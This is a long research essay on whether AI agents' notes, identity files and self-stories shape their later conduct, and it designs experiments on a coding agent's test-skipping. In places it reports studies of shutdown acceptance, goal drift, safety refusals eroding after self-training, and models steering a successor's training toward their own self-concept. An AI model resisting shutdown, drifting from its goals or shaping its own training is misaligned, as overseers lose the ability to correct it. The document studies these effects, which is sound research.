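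The test would need to separate the effects of writing from those of reading. Some agents could write a reflection after each session and never see it again, like Pennebaker and Beall's students. If their weights are fixed, they should make the same choices on average as agents that wrote nothing. A difference would mean information was getting through some other way, such as comments in the code. As in the other tests, another group could read the same reflections labelled as another agent's, to check whether authorship matters.

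To test the effect of rewriting, the tester could start several copies of the agent with the same records, have each copy condense its notes many times, and measure its choices after every few rounds. If all the copies drifted in the same direction, the cause would probably be the model's tendency to describe agents in a particular way. If they drifted in different directions, chance differences in the early rewrites would be a better explanation. A comparison group should keep the raw records so that the tester can separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of the original sessions.

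The tester could check whether wrong self-descriptions persist by adding "I prefer shipping fast to checking" to the notes file of an agent that normally runs its tests. In later sessions, users would ask for full test runs on some tasks and let the agent decide on others. Only the tasks where the agent decides are evidence of what it prefers, so an agent that weighs its conduct properly should correct the sentence only if it keeps choosing to run tests on those tasks.

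The remedies from the task studies are harder to apply to the values of an agent already in use. Xiong and colleagues could keep only the records that matched a correct answer, but there is no answer key for whether the coding agent should prefer speed. Someone has to decide which of its past actions the agent should imitate. If the agent decides, it may use the same values that the filter was supposed to check.

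## Testing whether a life story guides later conduct

Suppose the coding agent condenses six months of paragraphs about its work into this: "I used to rush. In March a bug I had missed reached users, and I learned to check my work." Each event happened, but the story leaves out most of the sessions. Unlike a dated list of the same events, it also presents the bug as the cause of a change and the agent as one that learns from its mistakes.

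People tell stories like this about themselves, and psychologists who study narrative identity think the stories affect what people do next. If an agent's story also guides its conduct, the developer would have to consider the plot of its identity file as well as check that every sentence is true.

### How people turn events into a life story

Dan McAdams began describing identity as a life story in the 1980s. *Adolescents’ Identity Formation* explains that, in his model, the story gives people a sense of who they are and a feeling of continuity.

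People build a life story from a few events that seem important and leave out most of what happens to them. They connect these events to themselves, for instance by deciding that a failed exam showed how stubborn they are. They also give the story themes, such as redemption and contamination. *Potentially therapeutic effects of telling and retelling meaningful life stories* (Otenen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) takes its examples of these two themes from McAdams and Kate McLean.

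- *Agency*: the narrator can influence their own life and bring about changes in it.
- *Communion*: the narrator is close to other people, through love, friendship or belonging.
- *Redemption*: something bad leads to something good. A woman's father dies, and his death brings her closer to the rest of her family.
- *Contamination*: something good turns bad. A narrator is excited about a promotion, then learns that it cost a friend their job.

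To collect these stories, McAdams's interviewers ask people to divide their lives into chapters and describe particular scenes, such as a high point, a low point and a turning point. They also ask what the next chapter might hold. Coders then score each scene. *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples*, a 2026 study, uses typical scales, with agency scored from −2 to 2 and meaning-making from 0 (the narrator draws nothing from the event) to 3 (the narrator reaches an insight). On scales like these, the coding agent's paragraph would count as redemptive because the bug led to better work, and would score above zero on meaning-making because the agent draws a lesson.

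Researchers usually have two or more people code the same stories and check how well the coders agree. The coders score how someone tells a story and don't check whether the events happened that way.

### Stories that changed before people did

In *Living into the story* (2012), Jonathan Adler followed 47 adults through psychotherapy. They wrote a personal narrative and completed a measure of mental health before therapy began and after every session, for 12 assessments in all. Adler's team coded the nearly 600 narratives for agency and coherence.

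Over the course of therapy, clients' stories rose in agency, meaning that clients described themselves as more in control of their lives, but did not become more coherent. Clients whose stories gained agency also tended to improve in mental health, and the change in the story came first. This held across differences in personality traits and demographics. If agents resembled these clients, describing the agent as able to choose would matter more in an identity file than giving a consistent account.

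William Dunlop and Jessica Tracy (2013) studied behavior rather than the feelings Adler had measured. They asked recovering alcoholics to describe their last drink. Those who had been sober for more than four years were more likely than those sober for six months or less to tell a story of self-redemption, in which a bad experience led to a positive change in who they were. This comparison can't show that the story helped, because people who have been sober for years already have a positive change to describe. Dunlop and Tracy therefore followed the newly sober group over the next few months. Of those who had told a self-redemptive story, 83% stayed sober until the next assessment, compared with 44% of the others.

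In a study of smokers, a much shorter self-description also predicted later behavior. Robert West reported in 2006 that people who thought of themselves as ex-smokers a week after quitting were more likely to be abstinent six months later.

### What the order in time leaves open

A better story may be only a sign of recovery. The timing in Adler's study rules out the simplest version of this, in which people recover and then revise the story to match, but a third factor could still affect the story early and the outcome late. A client might start a new job, write about it with more confidence that evening, and feel less depressed a month later. A good therapist might also change how clients talk before changing how they feel. Everyone in the study was in therapy and wrote after each session, so no group had only therapy or only writing.

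The two measures may also overlap. Someone who writes "I can handle this now" scores higher on agency but is partly reporting that they feel better. Agency scores could then rise first simply because a free narrative picks up improvement sooner than a questionnaire.

The drinkers who told redemptive stories may have had milder problems or more support. Dunlop and Tracy adjusted for the severity of people's dependence and their involvement in a recovery programme, and the difference remained. But researchers can only adjust for what they have measured. A newly sober person may sense how likely they are to drink again and tell a hopeful or a gloomy story accordingly. The story would then predict whether they drink again, but changing it would not change the outcome.

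McCoy and Dunlop found in 2017 that adult children of alcoholics who told more redemptive stories had worse emotional functioning, so these stories are not linked to better outcomes in every group either.

The same problem arises with an agent, because a file that describes the agent as checking its work may simply reflect a tendency that comes from the weights. But a tester can randomly assign different stories to copies of one model, which no researcher can do with a person's life.

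### Experiments that changed the story

Recent experiments have changed how people interpret part of their lives. In work that Rogers and colleagues published in 2023, people found their lives more meaningful after retelling them as a hero's journey, with elements such as a quest, allies, a challenge and a transformation. This result leaves open whether they went on to live differently.

Bauer, Walton and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct in *Depression-Reframing* (2026). They note that common stories about mental illness treat it as a personal weakness that will always stop people from reaching their goals, and ask whether such stories are self-fulfilling. They gave people who had experienced depression a short exercise that presented their depression as evidence of strength. Two weeks later, these people reported completing 64% of a goal, compared with 43% in the control group,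 according to PsyPost's *Psychologists developed a 20 minute tool to help people reframe their depression*.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the participants reported their own progress, and people who have recently heard that they are strong may judge the same progress more generously. The exercise also changed the meaning of only one part of a life story. It may have worked by reducing shame or raising confidence, which a plain statement such as "people who have had depression are as capable as anyone else" might do without any narrative.

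The researchers supplied the new interpretation, so the experiment is more like a developer editing an agent's identity file than an agent writing its own. It gives some reason to expect that reinterpreting past events can affect what people do, even when someone else proposes the interpretation. It provides little evidence about stories that people arrive at by themselves.

### Schechtman and Strawson on whether people live by a story

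Philosophers disagree about how much a life story shapes the person who has one. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argues that the actions, experiences and traits that truly belong to a person are those that form part of their self-narrative. On this view, the narrative describes a person and also partly makes them who they are.

For Schechtman, most of a person's narrative is an implicit sense of where their life has come from and where it is going, which affects how they experience the present. They don't have to write or recite an autobiography, but they must be able to explain parts of the narrative when asked, and it must fit basic facts about the world. A man who sincerely believes he remembers commanding an army at Waterloo fails the second condition.

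Galen Strawson rejects this picture in "Against Narrativity" (2004). He denies both that people normally experience their lives as a story and that they ought to. Some people feel that the self they are now was there in the remote past and will be there in the future. Others, including Strawson, do not, although they remember their past and know that they are the same human being. He argues that people like him can be just as loyal and responsible. Their past shapes them without a story, much as practice shapes how a musician plays even if she doesn't remember practicing. He also thinks that retelling one's past tends to distort it.

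In a 2007 reply, Schechtman set a weaker requirement for being a person. She argued that it is enough to recognise that one's past actions have consequences now, such as debts and obligations, even if one feels no closeness to the self who acted. Strawson accepts that he owes what he borrowed, so part of the remaining disagreement is about whether this recognition should be called a narrative.

Both philosophers' arguments can help us decide what to test in an agent, though neither was writing about software and an experiment on an agent can't settle what makes someone a person. By Schechtman's standard, a story would count as an agent's self-narrative only if it fit the facts and organised what the agent does, so a story that the agent loads and then ignores would not count. Strawson's musician resembles an agent whose habits come from training. If the coding agent checks its work just as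 carefully after a developer deletes the story about the bug, its carefulness didn't depend on that story.

### Agents that revised their own profiles

MicroVerse is the closest experiment to a study of life stories in agents. Ng and colleagues put 25 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in a simulated desert, where an agent dies if its water runs out, and let them edit their own profiles.

Each agent starts with a biography, values, moral boundaries, a personality and goals. The characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. One is a teacher looking for her scattered pupils, and another is a poisoner whose only boundary is that she will not kill a child. The agent sees its original and current profiles every turn, and can revise the current one in four steps:

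1. The agent takes an action, such as moving, trading or attacking.
2. If it thinks the turn is worth remembering, it writes a memory and scores its importance from 1 to 10.
3. When the scores of new memories add up to a set threshold, the software shows the agent both profiles and its most important memories.
4. The agent decides whether it has changed. The instructions tell it that most reflections change nothing.

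These steps resemble McAdams's account fairly closely. Scoring memories selects the events, and reflecting on them connects the events to the self.

In nine pilot runs of up to 300 turns, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group, 27 boundaries (24%), concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another agent, a cult leader, resolved not to use spiritual language to hide her will to power.

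The instructions never mention self-deception, so the agents didn't copy the idea from them. But the instructions tell each agent that it may deliberately revise who it is, and the software repeatedly puts an old and a new version of the agent side by side. Writing about the differences between the two versions is a natural response. Ng and colleagues add that training models to be helpful and harmless may also encourage this kind of language, and they do not treat the language as evidence of self-knowledge.

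Another possible explanation is that the model may be reproducing a pattern from human writing without detecting any failing in its own conduct. People write many redemptive stories, in which someone admits a failing and promises to do better. This is an inference that MicroVerse did not test.

In a separate study, the researchers varied the threshold for reflection. Each row of the table comes from a single run of 40 turns with all 25 agents.

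| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average turn of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

Agents with lower reflection thresholds revised earlier and more often. This is almost inevitable because an agent that reflects more often has more chances to revise, though a difference between five agents and one could also arise by chance. Likewise, if a developer asks an agent like OpenClaw's every few days what it has learned about itself, its identity file will probably change more often than if the developer asks once a month, whatever happens in between.

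The direction of the changes is less clear. At thresholds of 40 and 80, the ruthless characters gained two boundaries that protect others, but at 150 they gained none. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the threshold affects what agents write.

### What MicroVerse leaves undecided

The researchers call their findings descriptive. Their pilot used one model and had three runs for each of three levels of water cost. The same 25 characters appeared in every run and influenced one another, so the runs do not provide hundreds of independent cases.

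The coding is also weaker than in good studies of people. The researchers arrived at the figure of 27 by reviewing themes after seeing the data, and nobody has independently repeated that review. For other boundary changes they used a keyword list, with corrections by a single coder. The choice of method makes a large difference. In one pilot run, the ruthless characters added nine more boundaries than they removed, but the net gain fell to one after the researchers merged close paraphrases and excluded boundaries that did not protect anyone else. A developer who counts edits to an identity file could easily mistake rewording for moral change.

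Deaths also affect the results, because the pilot's self-descriptions come from the agents that lived long enough to write them. In the first pilot run at each water cost, three of the 25 agents survived at the lowest cost and none survived at the higher ones. Hale, the agent that kept revising its profile in one run, died in six of the nine runs before it had reflected at all.

The most serious gap is that there was no control group of agents without assigned characters. If agents with no biography also resolved to stop deceiving themselves, the cause would more likely be the model's training or the wording of the prompt's question about change than the biography. Ng and colleagues list this control among the comparisons still to run, along with a version with plenty of water and one that hides the original profile during reflection.

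Even with those controls, a revised profile would not show that an agent's values had changed. The simulation does not force agents to respect their boundaries, so the researchers could compare what each agent wrote with what it did afterwards. They recommend this comparison but have not yet reported one. They also recommend testing whether a revised profile predicts behaviour outside the desert.

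### What an identity file shares with a life story

An identity file can have much of the form of a life story. It can contain selected events, lessons drawn from them, explanations of the present in terms of the past, and statements of what the agent intends to do. The agent may also encounter its story more reliably than people encounter theirs, because the software can load the file into every session, while people can go for weeks without thinking about the turning points in their lives.

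But people tell their life stories to others, and listeners help shape them. *Narrative as active inference*, a theoretical paper, argues that even a life story without contradictions is incoherent if people in the narrator's social world can't understand it. Listeners can also object, as a sister might if she was there and remembers it differently. In *Sustainable recovery*, researchers asked 178 members of Alcoholics Anonymous how telling their story to other alcoholics helped them stay sober. Members said, among other things, that it reminded them of a painful past, made them feel less alone in their problem and let them help someone else. The researchers interpret the stories as self-persuasion. The survey relied on members' own explanations, so it can't show that telling the stories kept them sober, but several of the benefits they named depend on having an audience.

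An identity file may have no audience except the agent, but OpenClaw's rule that the agent should tell the user about changes to the file at least gives the user a chance to disagree. If the agent resembles the students in Cologne, who relied less on their description of Michael after hearing that it had failed, a user who rejects the new story should weaken its effect on the agent. Nobody has tested this with identity files.

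Culture also shapes which stories people tell. *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults* describes redemption as a *master narrative* in the United States, a template that Americans readily understand and value. Most research on narrative identity comes from the United States, so some of its findings may depend on that template. Life stories also differ between Turkey and Germany, according to *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey*.

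A language model has learned story templates from many cultures, but it has not grown up among people who reward some stories and question others. It may use whichever template is most common in its training data. It could then write a redemptive summary of the coding agent's six months whether or not the agent's work had improved. A tester could check this by asking for the same summary in several languages and from logs in which the work improved, worsened or stayed the same.

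Life stories also take years to form. People first develop one in adolescence and keep revising it, and they have many other memories that never became part of it. The characters in MicroVerse had complete biographies on their first turn, describing events they had never experienced. Someone can replace an agent's whole story or restore an earlier version in a second, and the agent may have no other memories that conflict with the new story.

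People also change a story as they retell it. Otenen and colleagues had 249 people write about a meaningful memory, and again three or four days later. Both versions were about the same length, but the positive and negative emotions were weaker in the second. The researchers suggest that retelling lets people reframe a memory. But everyone in the study retold their memory, so the passage of time alone might have weakened the emotions. An agent that rereads its file gets the same words each time, so its story changes only if the agent or someone else rewrites the text.

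### Separating the plot from the facts

To find out whether a story guides the coding agent's conduct, a tester can keep the events the same and change only how the text connects them. New sessions would receive one of four files about the months before and after the bug:

- a dated list of what happened
- the same list, followed by "I check my work"
- a redemptive story, in which the bug taught the agent to check its work
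- a contamination story, in which the agent's work was reliable until the bug and has been poor since

The tester would then count how often the agent runs its tests when nobody has asked it to. The redemptive story includes a statement that the agent checks its work, which the agent may follow like any other instruction, so the tester would also need to compare the story with a plain list that includes the same statement. If that list has just as much effect, the plot contributes nothing.

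The contamination story is useful because it should change how much an agent tests in opposite directions, depending on how the agent uses the file. If the agent treats the file as evidence, it should test more, since its recent work has been unreliable. If it continues the story in character, it should test less, as someone who has given up might. People could do either, but the studies of therapy and sobriety suggest that a gloomy story tends to go with worse outcomes.

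The tester should also use tasks unrelated to code, such as checking the figures in a report. A person who has come to see themselves as careful might be careful in those tasks too. If the agent's behaviour changes only on tasks involving similar bugs, it may have learned a narrower lesson about testing code.

These files come from the tester, and an agent might respond differently to a story it wrote itself. To test this, several copies of the agent could write their own stories from different logs, and two coders could score the stories for agency and redemption. The software would then swap some of the stories at random but still present each one as the reader's own. If how carefully a copy works afterwards depends on the story it was given, the story itself affects conduct. If it depends instead on the copy's original logs and code, the story was probably only describing work that was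 already careful.

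## What differs when notes, copies and training replace human memory

A developer who dislikes what a coding agent has written in its identity file can restore last month's version. A person who has come to think of themselves as careless may change their mind again, but they can't return to the exact state they were in before.

### Restoring an earlier self-description

Stored text doesn't fade, whereas the opinion shifts in the Swedish political experiment had partly reversed after a week. False records and slanted descriptions could therefore affect an agent for longer than they affect a person.

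They are also easier to undo. If the weights haven't changed and the developer restores every stored file, the next session receives the same input as before the change, so no effect on the agent can remain. (The code it changed and the messages it sent are another matter.)

Restoring only one of the files may not be enough. Tallam tested this with an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description was an instruction to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, and the edited one was an instruction to be concise, decisive and sparing with caveats. While the edited version was in place, users repeatedly asked for speed, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to store. Tallam then restored the original self-description but kept the memories. GPT-4.1 scored the agent's answers on a scale of 1 to 7 for five ambiguous work problems, such as whether to roll out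 a security patch that might break a customer's system.

| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

About two-thirds of the shift towards a decisive style remained after the restoration:

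$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

Tallam concludes that restoring the visible self-description did not restore the behaviour because the memories carried the change forward. But those memories came from users who had asked for fast answers with few caveats. A careful agent might reasonably give short answers to a team that has asked for them, even if the edited self-description no longer affected it. To rule this out, Tallam would have needed to test an agent that received the same requests but kept the original self-description throughout. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect. The experiment was also small, with one model answering five tasks and one model judging the answers.

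A follow-up on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the judge with a measure of how far each answer's meaning was from that of the answer given under the original self-description. After the restoration, the average distances were 0.149 and 0.145, about the same as with the edited self-description alone (0.153 and 0.130). This time the memories were 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the edit, so their mere presence may have shifted the answers. GPT-4o mini's answers fell from an average of 1,580 characters at the start to 575 after the restoration, perhaps because the stored answers were so brief. Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from a general sensitivity to extra text.

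Clearer evidence shows that an agent's history can outweigh a change in its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit. They then rewrote the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted it when it could reason first, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. All of these are 2025 models, and the history was an open conversation rather than a file.

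An agent doesn't always follow its conversation history. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an incident in which an agent's persona dropped out of the system prompt but remained in the conversation. The agent contradicted its persona and then returned to it as if nothing had happened.

### What a saved self-description leaves out

A developer might keep an agent's description of itself as a backup of its character. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tested whether such a description is enough to reproduce the choices of the model that wrote it. Ten models described themselves and answered 110 questions with two options each, such as whether a headline should give a rounded figure or the exact one. The paper compared models on a scale where 1 means that two models match in how often they choose each option on every question.

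A fresh copy of the author scored 0.979 before reading anything and 0.918 after reading its own description, so the description made it less like itself. Unrelated prose of about the same length had a slightly smaller effect, which suggests that much of the change came from having extra text in the prompt.

On average, other models did not become more like the author after reading its description. They could imitate it when given a list of its answers to the test questions, scoring between 0.955 and 0.960. When the author's preferences came from a written policy, a description it wrote raised another model's score by 0.185, nearly as much as the policy itself did (0.198).

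When a developer replaces the model behind an agent but keeps its files, the new model will probably pick up preferences that someone wrote into the identity file. It may not pick up the tendencies that the old model had from training, even if the old model tried to describe them. A life story is therefore a weaker link between past and future for an agent than for a person, who also keeps the same brain.

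### Notes from copies and other models

People rarely have to ask whose memory they are remembering. A note-reading agent's files may contain entries from several sources, all under the heading "your notes":

| Writer of the note | Same weights as the reader | Same series of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's session | Yes | Yes |
| A copy working in parallel | Yes | No |
| The model that the developer replaced last month | No | Yes |
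| A different model on the same project | No | No |

The authorship effect, as defined earlier, depends only on whether the set-up presents a note as the reader's own. But a tester who calls a note the agent's "own" because the agent wrote it must also define what counts as the same agent, and the answer depends on the mechanism. For self-perception, it should be the same weights, because a parallel copy's conduct is good evidence of what the reader tends to do. For a promise to a user, it should be the same series of sessions, since a replacement model may have to keep its predecessor's promise. Without such a definition, claims that the agent was persuaded by its own arguments or remembered its own choice have no definite meaning.

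Models don't have a fixed answer to whether a copy is the same self, either. Hao and Ho told models that an identical copy was running elsewhere, with the same weights, context, goals and preferences. Without extra training, the models called the copy themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. Training on statements that "I" refers to the model's weights raised this to 70%, while training on statements that "I" refers to the current running process reduced it to zero.

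The training also affected how often the models accepted a proposal to shut them down and hand their work to a replacement, as the table shows.

| What "I" refers to | Identical copy takes over | Unrelated model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Current running process | 11% | 5% |

A label such as "written by another instance of you" could therefore mean "written by me" to one model and "written by someone else" to another. Hao and Ho used hypothetical multiple-choice questions and trained each version only once, but the average covers five different models.

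An agent can also pick up a habit from a history it didn't produce. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues pressured agents to abandon their profit goal. GPT-4o mini gave in, but the newer models hardly drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in its direction. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal.

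Menon and colleagues suspected that agents would be more likely to drift after reading their own messages. Their results don't settle this, because the test with an agent's own history and the test with an inherited history used different goals.

Several copies that read and write one file can also reinforce each other. Suppose that the coding agent skips its tests on a share *b* of tasks when the file contains no record of skipping, and that the share rises by *k* times the fraction *f* of entries that record skipped tests. If every task adds an entry, the fraction settles where

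$$f = b + kf, \quad \text{so} \quad f = \frac{b}{1-k}$$

With invented values of *b* = 0.10 and *k* = 0.5, the agent ends up skipping its tests on 20% of tasks. With *k* = 0.9, it ends up skipping them on every task, although without the file it would skip them on only 10%. The number of copies doesn't change the final rate, but ten copies add entries ten times as fast as one. If agents infer their values from records of conduct, sharing a file therefore makes the copies reach that rate sooner and become more alike than they would with separate files.

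### When notes become training data

If a developer trains the model on an agent's notes or transcripts, their effect can move into the weights. The agent may then act on an old note in a session that never loads it, and deleting the note won't prevent this. To undo the effect, the developer would have to restore the earlier weights, if someone kept them, and lose whatever else the model learned. Training also allows writing to affect an agent that never rereads it, as writing may have affected the students who left their essays in a box.

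In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open-weight models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. GPT-4o had written each set of reactions from the viewpoint of someone with a single belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable. The models were then given kinds of questions they had not trained on, such as why something had happened or what they would do next, and a choice of replies. They chose the reply that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

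The training affected behaviour too. The researchers asked factual questions that models trained on the "incapable" and "capable" beliefs could both answer correctly. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. They were also 9 to 14 points more likely to stop trying after hearing that an answer was wrong.

Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in four ways during training. The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices shifted towards the belief.

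| Presentation in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Authorship alone does not seem to explain the difference in training effect between the first two rows, because the thought record was also the model's own and had less effect than another person's thoughts. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model producing the sentences as its own replies, though the four versions also differed in format. An agent's notes resemble the thought record, while its transcripts contain its replies, so training on transcripts may change a model more than training on notes with the same content.

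When the researchers put the belief in the prompt instead, they reproduced the changes in behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. A file that describes an agent as incapable might therefore have similar effects without any training, but only while the file is loaded.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on such records to see whether they would predict their own behaviour better. The training sometimes improved predictions of the recorded behaviour, but it also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

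Training data can have side effects even if it never mentions the model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained on tasks the models had generated themselves, and found that all of them had become less safe. One computer-use agent refused harmful instructions before training on its self-generated curriculum but carried them out afterwards.

Stored memories had a similar effect in a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, and 54.4% after three rounds of programming tasks in which it saved strategies for later use. Deleting those strategies would restore the original coding agent, but deleting the self-generated training tasks would not restore the original computer agent.

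If a developer removes self-descriptions before training, the model may still pick up the traits they describe, through *subliminal learning*. For example, a model that trains only on number sequences from a model with a strong preference for cats can pick up that preference. How much this matters in practice is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that the effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the model, and disappears when researchers train all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that traits can pass even between small models with different starting weights and different training data. These findings are compatible, since the first concerns the training method and the second concerns how similar the two models must be. A model that trains on its own transcripts is as similar as possible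 to the model that wrote them, so the training method is probably what matters for a developer.

Keeping the users' orders in the transcripts may also help, as the results on inoculation prompting suggest.

### Character that training put in place beforehand

Training gives the model a character before the agent writes its first note. That character could make the agent resist any note that contradicts it, which would weaken all the effects of self-description. It could also make notes that fit it affect the agent more than notes that conflict with it, so that the agent's revisions gradually bring its notes closer to that character.

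*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that trained characters resist attempts to override them. The researchers gave three small models eleven characters, such as sarcastic, loving or malicious. Each model first learned to imitate a larger model playing the character. The researchers then trained it on 10,000 reflections it had written about itself and 2,000 conversations it had held with itself. When they told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, the trained characters held up better on average than characters that existed only in a system prompt. An identity file loaded into the prompt may be as easy to override as those system-prompt characters.

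In a second test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary style, and the trained model had to continue. The table shows how well a classifier recognised the intended character in the continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Imitation and the model's own reflections | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

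Training the models on their own reflections and conversations therefore made them less likely to follow an earlier reply that didn't fit their character. But the classifier may have relied largely on tone, which the training changed more than the content of the answers. A single reply in the wrong style is also weaker pressure than a file that describes the agent as someone else. No model had a chance to revise anything, so the experiment couldn't test for a pull.

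Hao and Ho provide some evidence that models favour the self-concept they were trained to have. They asked each trained model to set the mix of training examples for its successor, and the examples could teach any of six ideas of what "I" refers to. Depending on the version, the models raised the share of examples for their own idea in 67% to 88% of answers. Versions of the same base model favoured different ideas, so the preference came from their training and not from a tendency they all shared. If notes work the same way, an agent that is allowed to edit its identity file would tend to rewrite it to match its trained self-concept. But the models were choosing training data in a hypothetical scenario, and Hao and Ho didn't test whether the models would resist a note that contradicted their self-concept.

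The same question arises for MicroVerse, where the pull could also come from the original profile, which Ng and colleagues kept in view beside the editable one.

None of these experiments measured resistance and pull together, which requires pushing an agent in both directions. Menon and colleagues' stock-trading tests come close, although they concern an agent's history, not its trained character. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit when the new goal was low emissions. In a separate test that required switching from low emissions to profit, they also adapted less well than most of the newer models. That looks more like inertia than a preference for one of the goals, though the two tests used different instructions.

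Maiya and colleagues have released their trained models, so a tester could give the loving and malicious versions of one base model the same neutral identity file to revise over many sessions. If each version moves the file towards its own character, its training is influencing the revisions. The tester could then give each version a file that describes the other's character and count how often its choices change. The two tests could give different results, because an agent might rewrite the file while barely changing its choices, or follow the file without rewriting it.

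## Building an experiment that separates the explanations

A coding agent might skip more tests after reading its note about speed because it responds to extra text of any kind in its context window, to the note's content, or to the label that presents the note as its own. A developer can separate these explanations by running the same tasks with five versions of the notes file.

### Measuring the choice

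The tester measures the preference for speed by how often the agent finishes a task without running the tests after its last change to the code. The tester can check this in the command log instead of relying on the agent's account. The tester should decide beforehand how to count unclear cases, such as an agent that runs only half of the tests.

Each task is a small coding job whose instructions don't mention tests. Running the tests takes a few minutes, and skipping them would be defensible. If the agent always runs the tests or always skips them, the notes can't make a difference, so the experimenter should try the tasks first and keep those where the agent sometimes skips the tests. A smaller set of tasks without code, such as checking the figures in a report, can show whether any change extends beyond software tests.

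The tasks also have to make clear that the earlier time pressure no longer applies. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that models infer a whole situation from small cues. For example, a model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may assume that competitors' prices have risen too. The tester should therefore use a new user and project, and state that there is no deadline.

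The tester can ask the agent what it values, but only in separate sessions, because answering could change what the agent does next. These answers can't replace the count: when Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, a model's own answers predicted its behaviour less well (+0.24) than other models' answers about themselves did (+0.35).

### Five versions of the notes file

| Version | Author named in the heading | Text of the note | Tests skipped (invented) |
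|---|---|---|---|
| No note | – | – | 10% |
| Neutral note | You in half of the runs, another agent in the rest | "I renamed a folder before the release. I prefer tabs to spaces. The user had asked for a blue logo." | 12% |
| Another agent's note | Another agent | "I skipped the tests before the release. I prefer shipping fast to checking. The user had asked for a blue logo." | 24% |
| Own note | You | The same text | 31% |
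| Own note with the order | You | The same text, but the last sentence is "The user had ordered me to hurry." | 15% |

Every run starts in a new session with a clean copy of the project. The software loads the file as it would in ordinary use, in the same place and format each time. The agent can't edit the file during these runs, so one run can't influence the next.

The neutral note shows how much any note changes the agent's behaviour. For the same reason, Dabas and colleagues subtracted the error rate under neutral memories from the rate under biased ones. In Cahyono's study, even a chat without the remark about anxiety made one model's answers less complete. The sentence about the logo keeps the notes similar in length, so the version with the order isn't a sentence longer.

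The two headings should differ only in the author they name, and neither should indicate how reliable that author is. The other agent should run on a different model, so that its habits aren't evidence of the reader's own.

The tester also needs to know whether the agent believes the heading. The tester could adapt a question from *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, which asks who wrote the preceding message and offers the assistant, the user and the system as answers, in varying order. A model passes if it answers "you" for its own messages at least 10 percentage points more often than for anyone else's. The tester would instead ask who wrote the notes, again in separate sessions, and look for a similar gap between the two headings.

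### What the invented results would mean

Three comparisons matter:

- *Context effect:* 24 − 12 = 12 percentage points.
- *Authorship effect:* 31 − 24 = 7 points.
- *Effect of recording the order:* 31 − 15 = 16 points.

Comparing another agent's note with no note would have given a context effect of 14 points. Comparing it with the neutral note instead removes the 2 points that might come from having any note in the file.

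Skipping falls by 16 points when the note records the order, as we would expect if the agent discounts conduct that an order explains. The fall is larger than the authorship effect, so the order must do more than cancel the influence of the agent's own name. It probably also weakens the effect of the note's content. The tester could check this with a sixth version, in which another agent's note records the order. If skipping falls there too, the order may lead the agent to give less weight to anyone's note, whether or not the agent draws conclusions about itself.

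These results would show that the same conditions matter in the agent as in people, but not that the cause is the same. They would still be useful to the developer, because relabelling the note as another agent's lowers skipping from 31% to 24%, while recording the order lowers it to 15%, close to the rate with a neutral note.

### How many runs it takes

The authorship effect is the smallest of the three, so it determines the size of the experiment. Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 24% and 31%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If every run is independent, the number needed for each version is

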